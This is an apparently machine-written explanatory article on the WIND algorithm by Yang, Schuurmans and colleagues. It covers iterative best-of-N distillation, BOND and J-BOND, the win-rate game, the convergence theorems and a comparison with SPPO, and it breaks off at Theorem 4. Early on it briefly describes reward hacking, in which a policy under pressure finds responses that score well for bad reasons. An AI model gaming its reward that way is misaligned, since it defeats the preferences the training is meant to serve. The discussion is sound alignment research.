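# Dale Schuurmans and coauthors on iterative best-of-N distillation: the WIND algorithm for aligning language models

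## Best-of-N sampling and the training method the paper sets out to speed up

Iterative best-of-N distillation trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model picks the best, and training makes answers of that quality more likely on the first attempt. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that only continues text into a helpful and safe assistant.

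Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, proved that repeated rounds of best-of-N distillation converge to an equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player tries to produce answers that beat the other's. A simpler game has almost the same equilibrium, as long as training only lightly penalizes departures from the original model. Their algorithm, WIND (for "win rate dominance"), solves the simpler game to reduce computation.

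Tong Yang, Zixin Wen, Shicong Cen and Yuejie Chi were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jincheng Mei, Hanjun Dai, Dale Schuurmans and Bo Dai were at Google DeepMind. The paper does not list individual contributions, so its results belong to the group rather than to Schuurmans in particular. It went online in October 2024 and appeared the following May in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics (Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven of the eight authors had already worked together on *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a way to allow for uncertainty in a reward learned from human preferences.

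### Rewards, win rates and the penalty for drifting

In this literature, a language model is a *policy* π, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Training starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually a model already trained on worked examples to follow instructions. A *reward model*, trained on human preferences, gives each response a numerical score r(x, y).

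One could simply push the policy towards the highest average score. But a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under enough pressure finds responses that score well for bad reasons, a failure known as reward hacking. It can also lose abilities that it had before. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term contains the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are equal. If π gives zero probability to responses that together have probability 1/2 under π_ref, and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The regularization strength, β, sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective. The policy that maximizes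 this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the scores dominate when β is small.

Scores have no natural unit, and the *win rate* avoids them. The win rate of one policy over another is the probability that a response from the first is preferred to a response from the second, a tie counting one half. Every policy has a win rate of 0.5 over itself. Putting the win rate over the reference policy in the place of the average score gives a second objective:

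P(π ≻ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Yang and colleagues favour the win-rate objective because common benchmarks measure something closer to a win rate than to a reward. It also needs only a judge, which can be any model that picks the better of two responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that when the judge simply compares scores, the win rate over the reference policy is itself an average reward, where each response's reward is the share of reference responses it beats. Switching from the original reward to the win rate keeps the ranking of responses but discards how much better one is than another.

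### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without any training. The reference policy generates n independent responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The response that best-of-N selects beats a fresh response from the reference policy with probability n/(n+1). If n + 1 responses are drawn from the reference policy, with n going to best-of-N and the last to its opponent, each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-N makes a response that outranks a share u of the reference policy's responses n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the responses best-of-N selects. Because ln u averages −1/n among those responses, the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

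The win rate is 0.667 at a divergence of 0.19 with n = 2, and 0.889 at a divergence of 1.20 with n = 8. Going from n = 8 to n = 64 takes eight times as many samples but adds less than 0.10 to the win rate, and it raises the divergence to 3.17.

Both formulas assume that the same response rarely turns up twice. Earlier papers had treated the divergence formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas are upper bounds. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. With n = 2, best-of-N returns the better one with probability 3/4, and its win rate is 0.625, where the formula gives 0.667. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formulas are accurate at moderate n for open-ended prompts, where any particular long response is improbable. For a prompt like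 "What is the capital of France?", the divergence formula is already a loose bound at n of about 20.

Best-of-N is hard to improve on as a way to raise win rate for a given amount of divergence. Lin Gui and coauthors showed in 2024 that, for small β and a suitable N, it comes close to maximizing the win-rate objective above. Its drawback is that the model must generate N full responses for every answer, for as long as it is in use.

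### BOND: the best of N in a single draw

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper first posted in July 2024, moved that cost from use to training. BOND stands for best-of-N distillation. It trains a policy to produce in one draw what best-of-N sampling would have selected from n draws, and for that the team needed the exact distribution of the winner, repeated draws included. Write F(y) for the quantile of a response, the share of reference responses that score no higher than y, and G(y) for the share that score strictly lower. Then:

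π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + G/F + (G/F)² + … + (G/F)ⁿ⁻¹]

The factor F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ suppresses poor responses exponentially as n grows. The bracket corrects for repeated draws and lies between 1 and n. For the worst possible response, G is zero and the bracket equals 1, because best-of-N returns that response only if all n draws produce it. For a good but rare response, F and G are nearly equal and the bracket is close to n. In the two-response example with n = 2, the better response has F = 1 and G = 1/2, so the formula gives the correct probability, 1/2 × 1 × 3/2 = 3/4.

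Comparing this formula with the solution of the standard objective shows that best-of-N is exactly the policy that maximizes "reward minus β times KL" when β is 1/(n−1) and the reward is ln F(y), the logarithm of the quantile, plus a term for repeated draws that is nearly constant when repeats are rare. The choice of n therefore sets the regularization strength, with β = 1 for n = 2 and β = 1/7 for n = 8. Because the logarithm is steep near zero, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd increases the reward as much as moving one from the 50th to the 100th, so best-of-N puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on finding excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this feature, together with the reliance on ranks alone, makes reward hacking less likely. The same logarithm appears in the game that Yang and colleagues found to underlie the repeated version of best-of-N.

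Training a policy to match this target requires a measure of the distance between them, and KL divergence provides two, one in each direction. The forward divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the responses that best-of-N selects. Reducing it amounts to imitating those responses, and the resulting policy can spread its probability too widely. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own responses. Reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning with the log-quantile as reward, which can make the policy collapse onto a few responses. Sessa and colleagues used the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the two. On a summarization task, equal weights reduced both divergences and raised the quantiles about as much as the backward divergence alone, while the forward divergence alone raised them less. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues,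 2025), developed at the same time, has the same target but uses only the backward divergence.

Training with a large n is difficult because imitating winners takes n draws for each example, and the formula raises the estimated quantile, along with any error in it, to the power n−1. Iterative BOND keeps n small and repeats the process instead. Best-of-2 applied to a policy that already performs best-of-2 is best-of-4 of the original, and ten such rounds amount to best-of-1024. In each round, the policy imitates the best-of-n responses of an *anchor*, which starts as the reference policy and is later updated toward the policy in training. In the summarization runs, one-off distillation with n = 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, while the iterative runs, with n = 2 or 4, kept improving and reached a given quality at about the same divergence.

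### J-BOND, step by step

The practical version of the algorithm, J-BOND (J for Jeffreys), fixes n at 2. For each prompt in a batch, the current policy writes one response and the anchor writes two, and the reward model scores all three. To reduce the forward divergence, the algorithm trains the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses. For the backward divergence, the policy's response receives a reward of −ln 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for drift away from the anchor and makes the response more or less likely according to the result. At the end of the step, the anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, 2% in the main experiments.

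J-BOND calibrates the −ln 16 penalty to the median response, since two anchor responses are far too few to estimate a quantile. A response at quantile F loses to both anchors with probability (1−F)², which is 1/4 at the median. The average penalty there is therefore a quarter of −ln 16, or ln(1/2), which matches the exact reward, the log of the quantile. At the 10th percentile the average penalty is −2.25 and the exact reward is −2.30, but at the 1st percentile they are −2.72 and −4.61, so J-BOND penalizes the very worst responses much less than true best-of-N would.

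Sessa and colleagues compared the gradual anchor with one they replaced outright every 50 steps, using Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model. Reward rose at the same pace in both runs, but the gradual anchor kept the policy closer to the reference.

They then compared J-BOND on the same model with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at four regularization strengths from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND obtained more reward for a given divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four strengths, and it did not require choosing a strength in advance. The table below gives the best checkpoints' scores on outside tests. The last three rows are average ratings by Google's Gemini model, from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better), in comparisons with models from the French company Mistral.

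| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Sessa and colleagues call J-BOND's advantage consistent and significant. It is consistent, but outside GSM8K and GPQA it is small, and the results come without margins of error. The side-by-side verdicts differ by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale that spans three points, which is weak evidence that anyone would notice the change in conversation.

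Google nevertheless used the algorithm in released models. In the first version of their paper, Sessa and colleagues (2024) wrote that J-BOND was used to fine-tune Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, but the conference version omits this. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement-learning phase relied on "improved versions of BOND" and of two techniques that average the weights of several reward models or several policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training after the text-prediction stage as similar to Gemma 3's, with a thinking mode added. It does not mention BOND, though the training may well have used a descendant of it.

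A model trained with BOND takes little compute to run, but every round of distillation has to collect several responses per prompt, and Yang and colleagues call the iterative algorithm "prohibitively expensive in practice". The objection applies more to the general method than to J-BOND. In the summarization experiments, Sessa and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt just to estimate quantiles. J-BOND draws three in total, and WIND draws two. Sessa and colleagues reduced the number in J-BOND for the same reason Yang and colleagues give, that generating text is the main bottleneck.

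## What repeated best-of-N converges to

A substitute for iterative best-of-N that uses less compute must still converge to nearly the same policy, so Yang and colleagues first worked out what iterative best-of-N converges to. They analysed an idealized version, Algorithm 1 in their paper, in which each round computes the exact best-of-n distribution of the current policy, π_t, with no training error. In the "no-mixing" case that distribution becomes the next policy, while in the "mixing" case the next policy blends it with the current policy and the reference policy.

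### Repetition without mixing

Without mixing, T rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-N from the reference policy, with N = nᵀ. If the highest-scoring responses to a prompt have a total reference probability of q, at least one of them appears among the N draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which tends to 1 as T grows. The policy therefore converges to one that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, in the same proportions as under the reference policy.

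Getting close to this limit can take many rounds. With n = 2 and q at one in a million, the best responses have more than half the probability after 20 rounds. A particular text of several hundred words might have a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and if it were the only best response, it would take 332 rounds to pass one half. For long answers, the limit shows the direction of training, but real training will stop well short of it.

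Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) had proved a similar result three months earlier in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They modelled an image generator that makes K pictures, a user who picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward), and a new generator trained on the picks. Repeating this process converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, the same limit as above. When K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as maximizing "reward minus β times KL" once with β = 1/t. Yang and colleagues wrote that no existing work characterized iterative best-of-N. Their interpretation of it as a game is new, but the claim is too strong for the no-mixing limit, which Ferbach and colleagues had already derived for a user who picks probabilistically rather than always choosing the best output.

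### Mixing and the log-win-rate game

In the mixing case, the next policy is a weighted product of three policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1:

π_{t+1} ∝ (best-of-n of π_t)^α₁ × (π_t)^α₂ × (π_ref)^(1−α₁−α₂)

Yang and colleagues set α₁ = η/[(1+βη)(n−1)] and α₂ = (n−1−η)/[(1+βη)(n−1)], where η is a step size and β is the regularization strength. The reference policy's weight is then βη/(1+βη), which grows with β. Their theorem allows any positive η, but the algorithm requires α₂ to be nonnegative, which is true only when η is at most n − 1.

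The game has two players, each of whom chooses a policy. Write F_π′(y) for the probability that a response from the opponent's policy, π′, scores no higher than y. This is a win rate in which a tie counts as a full win. The payoff to a player who chooses π is:

average of ln F_π′(y) over responses y drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Yang and colleagues printed this correctly in their first version, while the revised version mistakenly draws y from the opponent's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. When both players use the same policy, π̄, it has to be the best reply to itself. The payoff is the standard objective with ln F as the reward, so the factor exp(reward/β) becomes a power of F:

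π̄(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × F_π̄(y)^(1/β)

Apart from the correction for repeated draws, this has the same form as BOND's formula for best-of-N. But F now ranks a response against the policy's own responses, which improve as the policy does, instead of against the reference policy's.

By Theorem 1, Algorithm 1 converges if n is at least 2 and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. When both players use the limiting policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium of the log-win-rate game. The game has β = 0 without mixing, and with mixing it uses the same β that sets the mixing weights.

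The proof for the mixing case writes the best-of-n probability of a response as n · π(y) · F_π(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Substituting this into the update makes n cancel:

π_{t+1} ∝ (π_t)^(1/(1+βη)) × (F_π_t)^(η/(1+βη)) × (π_ref)^(βη/(1+βη))

Each round shifts probability toward higher-ranked responses, so the odds of any lower-scoring response against a top-scoring one keep falling. Because the odds cannot fall below zero, they converge, and so does the policy. At the limit, π_{t+1} equals π_t, and rearranging the update gives the equilibrium condition above.

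### The win-rate game

The log-win-rate game is awkward to solve. It is not zero-sum, so standard methods for two-player games do not apply, and it can have several equilibria. The logarithm is also hard to estimate from samples: a single comparison gives an unbiased estimate of a win rate, but if the response loses, the estimate of the logarithm is minus infinity. Yang and colleagues therefore turned to a game without the logarithm, in which one player chooses π to maximize the following quantity and the other chooses π′ to minimize it:

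P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Others had already proposed this game for training on pairwise preferences without a reward model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) included the penalty in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) studied the game without it in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

According to Proposition 1, the game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, π*, and for β > 0 it has no other equilibrium. The argument rests on symmetry. The win rate of π over π′ and that of π′ over π add up to 1, so if two players in equilibrium swap policies, the result is another equilibrium. With β > 0 there is only one equilibrium, so the two policies must be the same. With β = 0 there may be several, but in a zero-sum game any equilibrium policy of one player can be paired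 with any equilibrium policy of the other, so each can also face itself. The equilibrium satisfies:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp[P(y ≻ π*)/β]

The name "win rate dominance" fits this policy best at β = 0, where no policy beats π* more than half the time. With a penalty (β > 0), other policies can beat π* more than half the time, but only by moving so far from the reference policy that the added penalty outweighs the extra wins.

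### A prompt with two responses

An example, which is not in the paper, shows how the two games differ. A prompt has one good response with reference probability 0.2 and one bad response with 0.8. Best-of-2 without mixing raises the good response's probability to 0.36 after one round, then to 0.59, 0.83 and 0.97 over the next three.

For the mixing case, let p be the probability of the good response. F is 1 for the good response and 1 − p for the bad one, because the bad response can only tie with itself. At β = 0.5, the equilibrium condition reduces to p(1 − p) = 1/4, so p = 0.50. In the win-rate game, the good response's win rate exceeds the bad one's by 1/2 for any p. The good response's odds are therefore its reference odds of 1/4 times exp(1/(2β)), which gives p = 0.40 at β = 0.5.

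| β | Log-win-rate game, reached from the reference | Win-rate game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.974 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.9998 |

The log-win-rate column jumps at β = 0.5, while the win-rate column changes smoothly. Below that value, the log-win-rate game has no equilibrium in which the bad response keeps any probability, so the iteration converges to 1. Just below the jump, the two games give very different results, 1 and 0.41, and they agree again only when β is much smaller.

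Putting all probability on the best responses is an equilibrium of the log-win-rate game at every β. Against an opponent who always gives a top-scoring response, any worse response has F = 0, so log F is minus infinity. Giving that response any positive probability makes the expected payoff minus infinity, whereas the penalty for avoiding worse responses is finite (β ln 5, or about 1.6β, in the example). Whether the iteration reaches this equilibrium depends on β and on the starting point. A developer who mixes in the reference policy to guard against over-optimizing the reward model may therefore get no protection.

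The weakness comes partly from multiplying policies together, which can push an output's probability arbitrarily close to zero. Ferbach and colleagues also studied a version that trains each new model on a mixture of selected samples and reference data. If the reference data makes up a tenth of the mixture, every output keeps at least a tenth of its reference probability, no matter how many rounds are run.

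Collapse also depends on selecting by a single reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses retraining in which each selection uses one of two reward functions, picked at random. If the two rewards favour clearly different outputs, the model keeps some probability on the top-scoring outputs of each, roughly in proportion to how often each reward is used. Outputs that don't score near the top on either reward still disappear.

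### The missing correction for repeated draws

The formula for best-of-n in the proof of Theorem 1 leaves out BOND's correction for drawing the same response more than once. In the two-response example with n = 2, it gives the good response 0.40 and the bad one 1.28, which are not probabilities because they sum to more than 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the good response 0.24, but true best-of-2 gives it 0.36.

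Only the mixing limit depends on the formula. At β = 0.5, the probability of the good response under true best-of-2 converges to 1 rather than 0.50. At β = 1, it converges to 0.40, whereas the log-win-rate game has equilibria only at 0.25 and 1. Taken literally, the part of Theorem 1 about mixing is false for small sets of responses.

For long texts, the error hardly matters at first, because the correction is nearly constant and cancels in the rescaling. Sessa and colleagues also found that the correction made little difference in their experiments. The error matters more as the policy concentrates on a few responses and repeats become common. The correction favours high-scoring responses, so omitting it makes collapse look less likely than it is.

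### How close the two games are

Theorem 2 connects the games. At β = 0, the no-mixing limit is an equilibrium of both. For small positive β, the theorem bounds the distance between the mixing limit and π*, where distance means the sum over all responses of the absolute difference in probability. With q again the total reference probability of the best responses, and m the number of other possible responses:

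distance ≤ 4m · exp(−q/(4β))

The bound shrinks exponentially as β falls. It holds only if β is below q/(4 ln R), where R is the reference probability of the likeliest worse response divided by that of the likeliest best one. If R is 1 or less, it holds for any β. In the two-response example R is 4, so β must be below 0.036, and the theorem doesn't apply to any row of the table. The bound is also loose where it applies. Just below that threshold it is about 1, while the actual distance is less than 0.00001.

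The proof shows that each game's solution is close to a policy that produces only the best responses, then adds the two distances. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement only when the penalty has almost no effect in either game. It does not show that the two games balance winning and staying near the reference policy in a similar way, and in the example at β = 0.4 they do not.

The bound is much weaker for language models, because q is tiny for long texts and m is enormous. Two policies can be at most 2 apart, so the bound is informative only when it is below 2. If a prompt had only a million possible responses, all equally likely and one of them best, that would require β to be under about 0.00000002, far below the values of 0.001 to 1 in Sessa and colleagues' REINFORCE runs. At realistic settings, Theorem 2 gives a reason to try the win-rate game, but its bound doesn't show that the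 game's solution is close to that of iterative best-of-N.

Yang and colleagues tested how close the two policies are on a contextual bandit, a simplified problem in which every prompt has a short fixed list of responses with known rewards. They used 20 prompts with 100 responses each, drew the rewards from a normal distribution, and made the reference policy uniform. They ran the mixing version of Algorithm 1 and the exact version of WIND for 5,000 iterations each, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. The final policies were very close at small β, and the distance between them shrank quickly towards zero as β fell. In a separate run without a penalty, both algorithms converged to the same limit, and WIND converged slightly faster.

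They present this as support for the bound, but the bound is too large to be informative here. It runs from 308 at β = 0.01 to 386 at β = 0.1, and it would drop below 2 only at a β of about 0.0005. The experiment does support the broader claim that the solutions can be close when the theorem cannot guarantee it.

The uniform reference policy also makes the test easy. With no ties and equal reference probabilities, the equilibrium condition of the log-win-rate game forces total collapse onto the best response at every β below 1, so the experiment measured how close the win-rate solution comes to total collapse. Solving the win-rate condition for 100 equally likely responses gives the best one a probability of about 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.995 at β = 0.05. The distances from total collapse are about 0.6 and 0.01, so the two solutions are nearly the same only in the lower part of the tested range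 of β.

### Preferences that go in circles

Yang and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as the first game-theoretic understanding of iterative best-of-N "using a general preference model". In this literature, a general preference model usually gives the probability that one response is preferred to another, without deriving it from scores. Their model uses scores from a scalar reward, so the response with the higher score always wins and equal scores tie. Such preferences can't be cyclic, because no three scores can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

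Groups of people can have cyclic preferences even when no member does. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups and three responses. One group prefers the second response to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A randomly chosen person therefore prefers the second to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each with probability 2/3. Without a penalty, the equilibrium of the win-rate game gives each response a probability of 1/3. A reward model has to rank the responses, and a slight difference in the groups' sizes is enough to make the policy with the highest reward always give the same response.

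Proposition 1 holds even when preferences are cyclic, because its proof uses only the fact that the two win rates in any pairing add up to 1. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives the game from the same fact and uses the KL penalty to show that the game's equilibrium is unique, without assuming a reward.

Theorems 1 and 2 do not hold when preferences form a cycle, because both depend on a set of highest-scoring responses, and a cycle has none. Best-of-3 has no winner if the three draws beat each other in a circle. Best-of-2 still has one, but repeating it need not converge. Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and that the policy starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. After three rounds of best-of-2 they are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42, so C has replaced A as the most likely response. The product of the three probabilities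 shrinks in every round, which moves the policy away from the equilibrium of 1/3 each, and the lead keeps rotating among the responses in ever larger swings.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. In their model of three or more labelers who each rank the responses partly at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and a response that beats every other by majority becomes increasingly unlikely. But the second result assumes that no response is overwhelmingly more attractive than the rest, which fits matters of taste better than questions with a right answer.

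Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured inconsistent judgments by having language models compare the answers of three other models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences violated it on 21% to 23% of prompts, however similar the models were. Part of the inconsistency came from the order in which the judge saw the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all prompts and both orders.

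Both judges are old, and the better one was far more consistent, so the preferences of current judges may fit a scalar reward even more closely. But WIND compares two answers from the same policy, which resembles the case where GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent. Yang and colleagues used a pairwise judge in their language-model experiments, so the assumption behind Theorems 1 and 2 may not hold even there.

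## How the WIND algorithm works and what is proved about it

WIND finds the equilibrium of the win-rate game by repeating one update. Yang and colleagues' Algorithm 2 computes the update exactly, which is possible only when there are few enough responses to list. Their Algorithm 3 approximates it by training a language model on sampled responses.

### The exact update

With step size η, the exact update is:

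π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1/(1+βη)) × π_ref(y)^(βη/(1+βη)) × exp[η/(1+βη) × P(y ≻ π_t)]

The first two factors blend the current policy with the reference policy, which limits drift from the reference. The exponential favours responses that often beat those of the current policy. At β = η = 0.1, the blend gives 99% of the weight to the current policy and 1% to the reference. In one round, the odds of a response that always wins rise by about 10% relative to one that always loses.

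Apart from the treatment of ties, this is the update of iterative best-of-N with mixing, with the win rate in place of its logarithm.

With β = η = 0.5 in the earlier two-response example, WIND raises the good response's probability from 0.20 to 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29 in the first three rounds. The probability reaches 0.38 after ten rounds, close to the equilibrium value of 0.40.

The update is a version of magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues published in 2023 as a method for solving games. Ordinary mirror descent uses only the current policy and the exponential term, without the reference policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that its policies can circle the equilibrium forever, and only their average converges. Using that average would mean storing every model produced during training. Magnetic mirror descent adds a "magnet",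 here the reference policy, which pulls the policy toward itself so that the final policy converges too.

### How fast the final policy converges

Theorem 3, which Yang and colleagues take from Sokota and colleagues, bounds the distance to the equilibrium π* after t rounds:

KL(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_0) / (1+βη)ᵗ

The guarantee requires a positive β, a step size η no larger than β, and starting and reference policies that give every response nonzero probability. At β = η = 0.1, the bound on the error shrinks by about 1% a round, so halving it takes about 70 rounds. At β = η = 0.01, halving it takes about 6,900 rounds. The guarantee is weakest at small β, where WIND comes closest to iterative best-of-N. Yang and colleagues trained their language models for only three rounds.

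Actual convergence can be faster. In the two-response example, the divergence after ten rounds is 0.0014, while the theorem guarantees only 0.012.

Like Proposition 1, Theorem 3 assumes only that the two win rates in any pairing add up to 1, so it also covers cyclic preferences. The limit on the step size matters when preferences are cyclic. Suppose three responses beat each other in a circle and the reference policy is uniform. With β = 0.01 and η = 1, a policy near the equilibrium moves about 3% further away each round. When preferences come from a reward, Yang and colleagues' proof of Theorem 2 shows that the update converges even if η exceeds β, but it gives no rate. Their bandit experiments depend on this result because they used η = 1 with β no higher than 0.1.

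Munos and colleagues' Nash learning from human feedback solves the same game, but its policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy. Yang and colleagues object that storing the blend takes extra memory. Generating text from the blend is also difficult, because computing its exact probabilities requires a sum over all possible responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, note that in practice Nash learning approximates this by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. WIND generates text only from the current policy and uses the reference policy only to compute training targets.

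The proved rate for Nash learning is also slower, with an error bound proportional to 1/T after T rounds. Reducing that bound to a hundredth takes a hundred times as many rounds, whereas under Theorem 3 with β = η = 0.1, the same reduction takes about 460 more rounds, however small the error already is.

### Learning from one comparison per response

The exact update needs each response's win rate against the current policy, which is an average over all possible opponents. Algorithm 3 turns the update into a regression problem, so it needs only a single opponent.

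The regression predicts *logits*, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking logarithms of the update gives:

new logit = (current logit + βη × reference logit + η × win rate) / (1+βη) + Z

The shift Z depends on the prompt but not on the response. Algorithm 3 replaces the win rate with the judge's verdict on one randomly drawn opponent, and trains the model to predict the result by minimizing squared error.

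This works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the noisy targets (Lemma 1). Suppose a response has a true win rate of 0.7, so its label is 1 in 70% of comparisons and 0 in the rest. The expected squared error of predicting c is (c − 0.7)² + 0.21. The 0.21 comes from the noise and is the same for every c, so the best prediction is still 0.7.

A long response rarely appears twice in training, so the same text almost never has several labels. The model has to average over similar responses instead, and the result depends on how well the network generalizes.

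Each round of Algorithm 3 draws M prompts and generates two responses to each from the current model. The judge compares the two. The algorithm computes a target for one response and uses the other only for the comparison. It then fits the model to all M targets, and the fitted model generates the responses in the next round.

Algorithm 3 leaves the choice of Z open. But if the logit is the log-probability of a whole response, Z must make the new probabilities sum to 1, and computing it exactly would require summing over all possible responses. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with their algorithm, SPPO, and replaced the unknown term with the constant η/2. That value is right if every preference is 50–50. If the responses have a strict ranking, as Yang and colleagues assume in Theorems 1 and 2, the right value is ln[(e^η − 1)/η]. This is 0.54η at η = 1 but 0.99η at η = 1,000, the η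 Wu and colleagues used in their experiments.

### Two alternatives to squared error

Yang and colleagues also propose two other losses for Algorithm 3. Both rearrange the logit formula to obtain ζ, the win rate that the new model's logits imply for a response. The *KL loss* treats ζ as the probability that the response wins and penalizes the model when ζ made the judge's verdict improbable. If the true win rate is 0.7, this loss is correctly lowest at ζ = 0.7.

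The KL loss takes the logarithms of ζ and 1 − ζ, so ζ must lie between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't keep it in that range. If Z is 0, every response starts the first round at ζ = 0, where the loss for a winning response is infinite. A better choice of Z can start ζ at 0.5, but at β = η = 0.1, raising a response's logit by 0.05 still pushes ζ above 1. A working implementation would have to limit ζ, whereas the squared loss accepts any value.

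The other alternative uses *noise-contrastive estimation*, which trains a model to tell real data from artificial noise. Here the real data are the judge's verdicts, and the noise is random verdicts that are wins with a fixed probability p. This loss needs ζ to be positive, which the formula does not ensure either.

The noise-contrastive loss also has an error as printed. For a losing verdict, it should compare the probabilities of losing, 1 − ζ and 1 − p, but it reuses the probabilities of winning. With p = 0.5, a true win rate of 0.7 gives a minimum at ζ = 0.75, and a true win rate of 1 gives a minimum at 1.5, which is not a probability. The responses are still ranked correctly, but the model learns the wrong win rates. Yang and colleagues' guarantee for Algorithm 3 covers only the squared loss. They expect it to extend easily to the other losses, but the noise-contrastive loss would need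 correcting first.

### Two responses per prompt or five

With the squared loss, WIND closely resembles SPPO, whose exact update is the same as WIND's when β = 0. SPPO draws K responses per prompt and compares each with all the others to estimate its win rate. Wu and colleagues used K = 5 and trained only on the highest- and lowest-rated responses.

SPPO was run with η = 1,000, and at that setting it did not follow its exact update closely. For a response that wins 90% of its comparisons, the target log-probability is 400 above the current one. But log-probability cannot exceed 0, so even a text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, or a log-probability of −230, can rise by at most 230. Training can therefore move the model only part of the way toward the target.

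Yang and colleagues argue that Lemma 1 makes SPPO's averaging unnecessary. Two responses per prompt are enough for an unbiased target, but the lemma does not show that two is the best choice when the total number of responses is fixed. With ten responses, WIND can make one comparison on each of five prompts. Splitting the ten into groups of five covers two prompts with ten comparisons each, or twenty in all. Each response is then compared with four others, which cuts the variance of its estimated win rate to about a quarter. But the larger groups cover fewer prompts and need four times as many judgments. The better choice depends on the resources needed to generate and judge responses, and on how much the prompts differ.

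Wu and colleagues tested a simpler estimate that used only the comparison between the best and worst responses. After three rounds, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 28.5% with all the comparisons. This benchmark compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The result suggests that precise win rates matter little in training. But the simpler version still generated five responses to find the best and worst, so the test does not show that two would have been enough.

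WIND has another advantage that Yang and colleagues do not mention. SPPO picks the highest-rated of five responses, which favours those that happened to face weak opponents, so it tends to overestimate the winner's win rate and underestimate the loser's. WIND avoids this bias because it does not select its training responses by their results.

### The guarantee for finite data

Theorem 4 extends the convergence result to Algorithm 3 with the squared loss, starting from the reference policy. With high probability, the final policy satisfies:

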